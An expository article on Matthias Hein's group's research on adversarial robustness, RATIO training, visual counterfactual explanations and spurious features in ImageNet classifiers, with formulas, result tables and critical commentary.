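# Matthias Hein's group on adversarial robustness, visual explanations and spurious features

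## Why is it hard to see what an image classifier has learned?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled images and then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled images not used in training. High accuracy does not show whether the classifier has learned to recognise the object or something that usually accompanies the object in photographs. Training and test images normally come from the same source, so the same things accompany the object in both sets, and a classifier can score well by recognising either.

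Matthias Hein's machine learning group at the University of Tübingen worked on this problem in four papers between 2020 and 2023. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) introduced a training method called RATIO in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV). Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) described a way to alter an image so that the change explains a decision in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, presented at the German Conference on Pattern Recognition (GCPR). Later that year, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues used an image generator for the same purpose in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, presented at the NeurIPS conference. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched for misleading cues in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs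 in 1,000 classes, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV).

### Features that accompany the object

Feeders in ImageNet's hummingbird class are an example of such a cue. People often photograph hummingbirds at feeders, and Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of the class's training images and part of one in another 15%. They call the feeder a correlated feature of the class, meaning that it often appears with hummingbirds but also appears in some images without them.

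A feeder becomes a spurious feature when a classifier uses it as evidence for "hummingbird". It becomes a harmful spurious feature when the feeder alone is enough for the classifier to label a picture "hummingbird", even with no bird in it. Neuhaus and colleagues make this distinction because relying on context is not always a fault. People also use an object's surroundings to become surer of what it is.

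A classifier can also confuse two classes that share a feature. Water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, and a classifier tends to associate the jet with whichever class shows it more often in training, then mislabel pictures of the other. The feeder causes both kinds of error. Several ImageNet classifiers label photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class and the bee is clearly visible.

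Test accuracy does little to reveal this, because feeders help the classifier recognize hummingbirds in the test set, where empty feeders are rare. The problems appear when a classifier is put to use. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that worked badly across hospitals because the network had learned to identify which hospital its training images came from.

Newer models have the same weakness. CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions, can recognise a water ouzel by the water around it, according to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025). In another example from that paper, CLIP mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah while attending to the animal itself, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model relied on the background. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies daisies more by the surrounding vegetation than by the flower. *Partition-Aware Unlearning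 for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that models that answer questions about images may rely on the background even when the object is missing.

### Small changes that flip a decision

Reading the network directly helps little, because its behaviour depends on millions of interacting numbers. Another approach is to alter the image and see what happens to the decision, but this has a difficulty that takes some arithmetic to explain.

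The input to a classifier is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these the network computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the decision. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ of an image $x$ into probabilities:

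$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

To state how far two images differ, researchers mostly use an $l_p$ distance:

$$\|x-z\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes, and with $p=2$ it is straight-line distance. Limiting the $l_1$ distance tends to concentrate the changes in a few pixels, while limiting the $l_2$ distance tends to spread them thinly over the whole image.

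An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that its true class stays the same, but the classifier's decision changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of why such inputs exist in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary image file records each value in steps of 1/255. If all 150,528 values moved by one step, nobody would notice. The $l_2$ distance would be only $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.5, compared with 388 between an all-black and an all-white image.

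The simplest classifier is a linear one with two classes. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses class A if the sum is positive and class B if it is negative. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the image scores +3, which corresponds to a probability of 95% for class A. Moving each value by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score contributes only 0.00004 per value, but together these moves lower the score by 5.9. The new score is −2.9, and the classifier now gives class B a probability of about 95%. Random moves of the same size would mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by about 0.015.

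Half the change would be enough. For a linear score $w^\top x$, a change can flip the decision once its $l_2$ length exceeds $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_2$, which is 0.77 in the example. This condition follows from the treatment of linear classifiers in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024).

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in whichever direction hurt the classifier most, raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read the digits easily. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that no explanation is widely accepted, and propose that networks pack more features into a layer than it has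 neurons. The features then overlap, so an attacker can change one of them by slightly changing many unrelated ones. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis showed that more overlap makes a network easier to attack and that training against attacks reduces the overlap. In a real image classifier they could show only the second effect, using an indirect measure.

The standard defence is adversarial training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write its objective as

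$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the correct label of image $x$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner part is a search for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that raises the loss on a given image the most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on these changed images. Because the worst change depends on the current parameters, the search must be repeated at every training step, so training takes a lot of computation.

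The method works because of the search. In an early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the rate stayed between 86% and 91%. A classifier is robust if it keeps most of its correct decisions under any change within a stated size. Ordinary classifiers keep almost none, even when the permitted change is small.

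### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names the changes to an input, ideally as small as possible, that would have produced a different result. The idea came from law and ethics as much as from computer science. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted explanations that a person could use without understanding the algorithm. In their example, an applicant learns that the bank refused a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000.

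Wachter and colleagues computed such explanations for a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. When they limited race to its two recorded values in the search, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, showing that the network depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

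A counterfactual for an image is a realistic, slightly changed version of it that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. For example, a horse might gain stripes and become a zebra. If the classifier has learned the wrong thing, the change should also reveal that.

The more common explanations for image classifiers are heat maps, which colour the pixels that most influenced a decision. A heat map shows where those pixels are, but not what about them mattered or what would have changed the decision. *SPELUNKA* (2026) adds that heat maps do not name the feature they mark. Citing Adebayo and colleagues, it also says that after-the-fact explanations miss cues nobody was looking for. Counterfactuals may well share this last weakness.

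With images, however, the search for a counterfactual goes wrong. Given an image $x$, a target class $t$ and a budget $\epsilon$ for the change, Augustin and colleagues define the visual counterfactual in the RATIO paper as

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{z \in [0,1]^d,\; \|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} \hat p_t(z)$$

that is, as the image within the budget to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the target class ($d$ is the number of values in the image). An attacker who wants the classifier to output class $t$ solves the same problem. Wachter and colleagues had already seen this and called an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". It did them no harm, as Boreiko and colleagues point out, because their own problems had very few inputs. With three inputs, any change is legible. With 150,528, the cheapest way to a new decision is the one in the worked example, a coordinated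 change to every value that nobody can see. The RATIO paper shows the outcome for an ordinary classifier: its confidence in the target class shoots up, and the image has gained nothing but fine-grained noise.

Wachter and colleagues suggested two solutions. The first is a distance that favours changes to few variables. The second is a requirement that the result come from a "possible world", which for images means it should look like a real photograph. Researchers still dispute whether either is enough. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) reject the second because other researchers have found adversarial examples among realistic images too. They defend the first, provided the distance compares images by the internal features of a robust network instead of by their pixels.

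### The same search in a robust classifier

The hope that robustness would help began with an observation by Tsipras and colleagues. For both ordinary and robust classifiers, they searched within a fixed distance of an original image for the image with the highest loss. With ordinary classifiers, the result looked to people like a noisy copy of the original. With robust ones, it showed features of another class and could often pass for a picture of that class.

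Tsipras and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each classifier uses. In an artificial problem they analysed, one feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many others are each barely informative. Together, the weak features give an accuracy above 99%, so ordinary training relies on them. But a small shift in each can reverse them all, and accuracy under attack drops below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses the one strong feature and keeps its 95% accuracy under attack. An attacker has to change something substantial to change that classifier's decision. Robustness can also reduce accuracy. In this problem, no classifier that is right at least 99% of the time without an attack can be right more than 19% of the time under attack.

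Tsipras and colleagues used a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes. They trained against changes of $l_2$ size 1 but made the pictures with changes of up to 40. The comparison with ordinary classifiers is fair because the same limit applied to them, and they still produced noise. A change of 40 can turn the object into a different one, and the results are then no longer adversarial examples in the sense defined above. Such large changes are useful for explanation, however, because a person can see what has changed. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory, and their argument about strong and weak features does not prove that a classifier uses the features in the pictures for its ordinary decisions.

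*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a later paper on image generation, still relies on this observation to justify steering its generator with a robust classifier. It also cites Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), who showed that one can arbitrarily change an ordinary classifier's gradients, which measure how each pixel value affects the loss, without affecting its accuracy. An ordinary classifier can therefore classify an image correctly even if its gradients don't point in a meaningful direction.

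Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this observation in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. When they changed an image to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class, features of that class appeared in the image. Using only a robust classifier, they could generate pictures, fill in missing regions and turn pictures of apples into pictures of oranges. The ImageNet classifier they used to generate pictures was right only 45% of the time.

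Some of Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifiers for horses and zebras relied on the background instead of the animal. In such a case, raising the score does not produce a convincing zebra. Santurkar and colleagues attributed this to an overly simple task and recommended richer training data. People can also use such failures to learn what a classifier has learned, and Boreiko and colleagues later proposed counterfactual images as a debugging tool for finding spurious features.

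## Does training for robustness make decisions easier to explain?

Adversarial training makes counterfactual images easier to understand, but robust classifiers are less accurate on ordinary images and are often confident about images that belong to none of their classes. Augustin and colleagues designed RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution) to reduce both problems. The in-distribution is the kind of image the classifier learns to label, and the out-distribution is every other kind.

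A classifier's probabilities always add up to 100%, even when the image shows none of its classes. If its ten classes are animals and vehicles and the image shows a teapot, the best it can do is give each class 10%. RATIO trains the classifier to do this, even when an attacker alters the image.

### How RATIO works

The loss is the cross-entropy between the probabilities $p$ that the classifier should give and the probabilities $\hat p$ that it does give:

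$$L(p,\hat p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log \hat p_j$$

For a labelled image, the target $e_y$ puts all the probability on the correct class $y$, so the loss is $-\log \hat p_y$. It is 0.1 if the correct class gets 90% and 2.3 if it gets 10%. For an unrelated image, the target is $1/K$ for every class. With ten classes, giving each class 10% produces the lowest possible loss, 2.3. Giving 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others raises it to 4.2.

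RATIO applies adversarial training to both kinds of image:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i} L(e_y,\hat p(z))\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_o} L(\mathbf{1}/K,\hat p(z))\Big]$$

The radius $\epsilon_i$ is the largest change to a labelled image that the classifier should withstand. The radius $\epsilon_o$ is the largest change to an unrelated image under which the prediction should stay even across the classes. The weight $\lambda$ is the ratio of unrelated images to images of the right kind expected in use, so at $\lambda=1$ the two are equally common.

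On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, each training step used 128 labelled images and 128 unrelated ones from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. For each labelled image, the program searched in seven steps for the change no larger than 0.25 (or 0.5 in a second version) that most favoured a wrong class. For each unrelated image, it searched in 20 to 40 steps for the change no larger than 1 that moved the prediction furthest from equal probabilities for all ten classes. It then adjusted the network to lower the loss on the altered images.

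Earlier methods are special cases of this formula. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives plain adversarial training, which does not limit confidence on unrelated images. Setting both radii to 0 gives outlier exposure, which trains the model to give even predictions on unrelated images but not on altered versions of them. Setting only $\epsilon_i$ to 0 gives ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), an earlier method by Hein and others that attacks the unrelated images but not the labelled ones. ACET was so hard to train that Augustin and colleagues had to use a smaller network for it on CIFAR-10 and could not get it to work on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. RATIO trained without these problems on both datasets.

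### Results on CIFAR-10

In the table, clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly after AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, tries to cause an error by changing each image by up to 0.5 in $l_2$ distance. For the worst-case AUC, Augustin and colleagues took unrelated images from sources they had not used in training and altered each by up to 1 to make the classifier as confident as possible. The AUC is the probability, given here in percent, that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher confidence than one of these altered images, so 50 is chance.

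| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Worst-case AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 42.0 |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 57.4 |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 84.3 |

Without an attack, the ordinary classifier distinguishes CIFAR-10 photographs from unrelated images well, with an AUC of 94.2. Under attack, it assigns higher confidence to almost every unrelated image than to a CIFAR-10 photograph.

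RATIO at radius 0.25 is as robust as adversarial training at radius 0.5, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 2.7 points higher. Compared with adversarial training at radius 0.25, RATIO's robust accuracy is 5.5 points higher and its accuracy on unaltered images is half a point lower.

The second term makes the classifier more robust on labelled images, which is surprising because it never uses them. Augustin and colleagues explain that both terms train the classifier to keep its prediction constant within a ball, so the unrelated images work as extra training data. The table supports this explanation. Outlier exposure used the same extra images without attacking them and gained no robustness, while ACET attacked only the extra images and reached 52.3%.

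The benefit depends on the data. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, RATIO's robust accuracy was only 1.8 points above that of adversarial training at the same radius. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the network learns little from the unrelated images because they are so easy to tell apart from house numbers. Clean accuracy dropped more on CIFAR-100, from 81.5% with ordinary training to 74.4% with RATIO, and robust accuracy reached only 42.4%.

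The CIFAR-10 results were the best of their time for $l_2$ attacks, but later models have surpassed them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking that Hein helped to set up, lists three RATIO models, the best with a robust accuracy of 78.8%. The top model there reaches 85.0%, with a clean accuracy of 95.5%. It uses the method from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023), which adds training images made by a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Wu, Song and colleagues also used generated images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* and reached 86.1%, with a clean accuracy of 97.0%.

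In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 20 robust CIFAR-10 models from this category with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 3.5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

### Are the explanations better?

The title of the RATIO paper claims that this kind of training "improves explainability". The evidence is example images and confidence curves, with no user study and no numerical score for the explanations.

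On CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues took test images that all their classifiers had misclassified and altered them to raise the confidence in a chosen class. With RATIO, cats gained pointed ears, cars gained wheels and deer gained antlers. But they report that plain adversarial training at radius 0.5 did about as well. They also found no method clearly better on Tsipras and colleagues' reduced version of ImageNet.

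The results on house numbers better support the title's claim. Adversarial training at radius 0.25 often produced distorted patterns, while RATIO at the same radius produced recognisable digits. The two classifiers were about equally robust, so the improvement probably came from RATIO's training on unrelated images.

RATIO's advantage is clearer in its confidence. In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues altered unrelated images to raise each classifier's confidence in the class it already predicted. Classifiers from plain adversarial training became highly confident before anything recognisable appeared, while RATIO's confidence usually stayed low until features of the class were visible.

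Before comparing the classifiers, Hein's group rescaled each one's confidence to match its accuracy on labelled images. On CIFAR-10 this raised RATIO's confidence and lowered the adversarially trained model's, so the rescaling cannot be the reason for RATIO's low confidence.

A counterfactual explains a decision only if the visible change caused the classifier's output to change. If the classifier's confidence is already near 100% while the image shows only noise, the ears or wheels that appear later explain little.

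With RATIO, the confidence still sometimes rose to 100% when the picture showed hardly any features of the class. When a picture of a car was changed to make it a truck, the classifier's decision flipped, but a person could learn little from the result. CIFAR-100's classes for girls, boys, women and men came out distorted, perhaps because RATIO trains the classifier to be unsure about unrelated images, many of which contain people.

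In larger photographs, new features often lay half-transparent over the old object, or several dog heads appeared instead of one. Augustin and colleagues attributed these flaws to the $l_2$ limit, which spreads changes thinly across the image, and suggested a limit that would keep changes more local.

### Meaningless patterns and misleading objects

When the target class was "fish", the RATIO classifiers added a human to the image. Training photographs of fish often show the angler with the catch, and the classifiers had learned to treat a person as evidence for a fish. The result fails as a picture of a fish but is useful as an explanation because it exposes this learned association.

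Yet Augustin and colleagues also write that adversarial training on unrelated images keeps "spurious features" from changing the classifier's confidence. They use the term for pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person, like the noise in an ordinary classifier's counterfactuals, rather than for real objects that happen to accompany the class, such as an angler or a hummingbird feeder.

Robust training suppresses the meaningless patterns because a small change can create or erase them. A small change can't easily erase an angler, so training against attacks on the labelled images does little to stop the classifier from relying on anglers. RATIO's second term might help if the unrelated images show people without fish, but it was not enough in this example.

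Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can even increase reliance on such objects. They analysed a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from normally distributed features $X$, using weights $\theta$. Only the core features determine $Y$, apart from random noise. The others are spurious, meaning that they are correlated with the core features but add no information about $Y$ once those are known. Ordinary training with enough data therefore gives the spurious features no weight.

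An attacker now changes the features by up to $\epsilon$ in $l_p$ distance. The largest squared error the attacker can cause is

$$\big(|Y-\theta^\top X| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

Averaged over the data, this becomes

$$\big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\big)\sigma_\theta^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error. Adversarial training therefore has to keep two things small, the ordinary error and the size of the weights. How it measures that size depends on the attack.

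Suppose a spurious feature is almost a copy of a core feature. A weight of 1 on the core feature alone then predicts about as well as a weight of 0.5 on each. Against $l_2$ attacks ($q=2$), splitting the weight reduces the term $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ from $\epsilon$ to $0.71\epsilon$. Against $l_1$ attacks, only the largest weight counts, so the term falls to $0.5\epsilon$. In both cases the attacker must divide a limited perturbation among the features, so a model that uses more of them is harder to attack.

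An $l_\infty$ attack can change every feature by the full allowed amount at once, so its effect on the output grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the core and spurious features vary on the same scale, splitting the weight between them doesn't make the model more robust. But if the spurious feature's scale is three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it contributes as much to the output as a weight of 1 on the core feature, so relying on it does make the model more robust.

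This is compatible with the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where the discarded features were the ones a small shift could reverse. Adversarial training favours features that are hard to change with small perturbations, whether or not they belong to the object, and a background can be harder to change in this way than the object in front of it.

The linear model assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which may not hold for real images. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also compared twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, ten trained against $l_2$ attacks and ten against $l_\infty$ attacks, with ordinary classifiers of the same two architectures.

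In one test, they used images in which the background was replaced with one from another image, either of the same class or of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a classifier depends on the background. This difference was larger than for ordinary classifiers in nine of the ten $l_2$ models and five of the ten $l_\infty$ models. The most robust $l_2$ version of a ResNet-50 network lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background came from a random class, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

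They found the same with Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training images show water birds over water or land birds over land. They retrained only the last layer of each classifier, then compared its accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten $l_2$ models and six of the $l_\infty$ models had a larger gap than the ordinary classifiers.

Robust classifiers are less accurate on ordinary images, which could distort such comparisons. The ResNet-50 above scored 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, against 75.8% without adversarial training. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on harder images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. The ratio was about the same for all models on images with noise or blur, which affect object and background alike, but it was lower for the robust models on household objects photographed in people's homes. Those photographs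 also show objects from unusual angles, so the results with swapped backgrounds are more direct evidence that context is the cause.

The effect mostly grew with the size of the attack used in training. Moayeri and colleagues used attacks up to an $l_2$ radius of 5, while RATIO's largest radius for labelled images of this resolution was 3.5. They did not test RATIO, so it is unclear how much its training on unrelated images reduces the problem.

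Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the trade-off disappears. They studied a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label and how easily each feature separated the two classes. To simplify the mathematics, they trained a classifier, used it to attack the training data once, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then measured accuracy on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

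With $l_\infty$ attacks, the second classifier often did better than the first when the correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, it did better only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier to learn and the correlation was strong, both $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ attacks could make the second classifier do worse than the first. Experiments with full adversarial training showed the same pattern, but they used only artificial data with two features, because it is hard to measure how separable a feature is in real images. Wang and colleagues found no consistent improvement with $l_2$ attacks, the kind RATIO uses.

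## How are counterfactual images made, and can they explain ordinary classifiers?

In RATIO's counterfactuals, half-transparent features often covered the original object, a flaw that Augustin, Meinke and Hein attributed to the $l_2$ limit. Boreiko and colleagues kept the same search but measured distance differently.

### Keeping the changes on the object

A short calculation shows why the distance matters. Let $w_i$ be the gradient for pixel value $i$, meaning how fast the log-probability of the target class rises with that value. For small changes the classifier behaves almost linearly, so the best change $\delta$ of a given $l_p$ size is the one that makes $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ largest. Leaving aside the limits of 0 and 1 on each value, the solution is

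$$|\delta_i| \propto |w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

If one value has ten times the gradient of another, it changes ten times as much with $p=2$ and a hundred times as much with $p=1.5$. Weakly relevant background pixels therefore still change with $p=2$. As $p$ approaches 1, almost all the change goes to the few values with the largest gradients.

In line with this calculation, the $l_2$ limit changed the background of ImageNet photographs along with the object, while the $l_1$ limit gave single pixels extreme colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose $p=1.5$ as a compromise.

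This choice made the search harder. The usual method takes a step along the gradient and then moves to the nearest image within the budget, but no efficient way to find that nearest image is known for $l_{1.5}$. The Frank-Wolfe method does not need it. At step $k$ it finds the permitted image $s^k$ that the current gradient favours most, and moves part of the way towards it:

$$x^{k+1} = (1-\gamma^k)\,x^k + \gamma^k s^k, \qquad s^k = \arg\max_{s\,\in\, B_p(x_0,\epsilon)\,\cap\,[0,1]^d} \langle s, \nabla \log \hat p_t(x^k)\rangle$$

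Here $B_p(x_0,\epsilon)$ contains all images within distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x_0$. Any weighted average of two images in this set is also in the set, so the search never leaves it. Auto-Frank-Wolfe, the version by Boreiko and colleagues, shrinks the fraction $\gamma^k$ as the search proceeds and cuts it further when progress stalls, so nobody has to tune it for each classifier.

To compare the three distances, they used a ResNet50 network adversarially trained against $l_2$ attacks and then briefly against $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ attacks. Eighteen machine learning researchers looked at counterfactuals for 94 images and marked which were realistic, which showed meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes.

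| Distance | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| $l_{1.5}$ | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| $l_2$ | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The $l_{1.5}$ images were clearly better than the $l_1$ images. Their lead over the $l_2$ images was statistically significant for realism and subtlety, but the test assumes that all answers are independent, and the same few people rated many images. Even with the best distance, raters judged the images realistic less than half the time.

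A second measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means more realistic images. $l_{1.5}$ scored slightly better than $l_2$ (14.8 against 15.5), but without the extra training $l_2$ scored better (15.6 against 16.4), so the best distance depends partly on the classifier.

Robustness alone does not determine the quality of counterfactual images. On CIFAR-10, RATIO's $l_2$ counterfactuals had an FID of 19.1, while those of a slightly more robust classifier had an FID of 34.9. Most of RATIO's lead came from counterfactuals that started from unrelated images, the kind RATIO uses in training.

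Some changes are too large for any such budget. For example, a soccer ball did not become a tennis ball, because turning black and white pixels yellow changes their values a lot. The classifier's confidence stayed below 80%, so a user could at least recognise the failure.

### Watermarks and shark cages

The sparse counterfactuals led to two discoveries about ImageNet. When Boreiko and colleagues changed pictures of other things, such as bell peppers, into "granny smith" apples, letter-like shapes kept appearing. Almost none of the class's training images contain text as such, so the researchers suspected watermarks. They checked the 1,300 training images by hand and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the photo agency iStockphoto.

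They then added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test images. Precision for the class is the share of images the classifier labels "granny smith" that really belong to it. It fell from 90.3% to 53.2% for an ordinary ResNet50, and from 90.3% to 68.3% for a much more accurate network that had also been trained on a far larger private collection of images. The watermark, first noticed as a cue in a robust classifier's counterfactuals, therefore misled ordinary classifiers too.

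The percentages for the ResNet50 are consistent with a test set containing 30 pictures of the class. If so, the watermark raised the number of images wrongly labelled "granny smith" from 3 to 22, which is still few among some 30,000 test images. It also reduced overall accuracy from 76.0% to 62.3%, because its lines resemble parts of bows, safety pins and reels. But "granny smith" gained 19 wrong images, and it would have gained only about 4 if the extra errors had been spread evenly across all 1,000 classes.

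The other discovery came from a picture of a coral reef. Its counterfactual for "tiger shark" showed a shark, but the one for "white shark" showed only a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks include bars of the cage that protects the diver. The evidence here is the counterfactuals and the training photographs, without an experiment like the one with the watermark.

Boreiko and colleagues point out that they found the cages without using any pictures of white sharks. A heat map can only mark what is in an image, so it could have revealed the cages only in a photograph that contained one. A person still had to notice the pattern and guess its cause.

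### Adding an image generator

Sparse counterfactuals work only for robust classifiers, and the robust ResNet50 labelled just 57.5% of test images correctly. Later in 2022, Augustin and colleagues used a diffusion model to try to explain ordinary classifiers, which are more accurate. The diffusion model was trained without class labels, so it had no information about which class to draw.

Instead of starting from pure noise, Augustin and colleagues add noise to the original photograph, but only up to the halfway point of the process, and let the model remove it again. Enough of the photograph survives to preserve its layout. At each step the model proposes an average $\mu_\theta$ and a spread $\Sigma_\theta$ for the next, less noisy image, and the method shifts the average:

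$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta + \Sigma_\theta\,\|\mu_\theta\|_2\left(0.1\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|_2} - 0.15\,\frac{g_d}{\|g_d\|_2}\right)$$

The gradient $g_c$ points towards a higher probability of the target class, and $g_d$ points away from the original photograph, measured in $l_1$ distance. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps their relative sizes fixed, so the same two weights work for different images and classifiers. Ordinary classifiers have not learned to label noisy images, so the method gives the classifier an estimate of what the current image would look like without noise.

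This was not enough for ordinary classifiers, whose gradients still produced almost invisible changes, as in an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues therefore also used a robust classifier and combined its gradient with the ordinary classifier's by a method they call cone projection.

The method uses a cone containing every direction within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient. If the robust classifier's gradient lies inside the cone, the method uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the method projects it onto the nearest line on the cone's surface. The result is 30 degrees from the ordinary classifier's gradient, so a small step along it should still raise that classifier's score for the target class.

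Augustin and colleagues write that this is always so, but their formula guarantees it only when the two gradients are less than 120 degrees apart. If the angle between them is $\theta$ and the robust gradient is $w$, the projection has signed length $\|w\|_2\cos(\theta-30^\circ)$ along the line. Beyond 120 degrees this length is negative, so the step points backwards and lowers the score. Such an image has nearly 200,000 values, and in a space with that many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so the exception may be rare in practice.

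Augustin and colleagues compared the method with sparse counterfactuals and with Blended Diffusion, a text-guided image editor that they adapted to the task. To compute FID, they changed images from one group of classes into images of classes from another group, then compared the results with real photographs of the second group. Unchanged images would have scored 41.5. Twenty researchers also rated 44 counterfactuals.

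| | Sparse | Diffusion | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 25.6 | 17.6 | 27.9 |
| Average $l_2$ change | 26 | 48 | 108 |
| Average confidence in target class | 94.5% | 93.2% | 82.5% |
| Rated meaningful | 48.4% | 62.0% | 38.7% |
| Rated realistic | 24.6% | 34.7% | 52.2% |
| Rated subtle | 50.6% | 45.0% | 31.0% |

The diffusion method showed the target class best but changed the image almost twice as much as the sparse method. Blended Diffusion scored highest for realism, partly because it sometimes left the picture nearly unchanged. When it was used to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, 80% of raters found the result realistic but only 20% saw meaningful gorilla features.

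The sparse method had a budget of 150 in this comparison, three times the 50 that Boreiko and colleagues used in their own study. The larger budget raises confidence but tends to make the images less realistic. More importantly, all these tests used the robust ResNet50 classifier, which needs no cone projection. The results therefore don't measure how well Augustin and colleagues' method explains ordinary classifiers, for which they offered example images.

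### Do the visible changes come from the classifier?

A counterfactual for an ordinary classifier now depends on the classifier, the robust helper and the generator. Its visible features could therefore come from the helper or the generator rather than the classifier.

The geometry makes this a serious objection. If the two gradients are perpendicular, a step of length 1 moves 0.87 along the ordinary classifier's gradient and 0.5 along the helper's. The ordinary gradient alone hardly changes the image visibly, so its part of the step could be flipping the decision with the usual invisible noise while the helper's part produces the visible changes.

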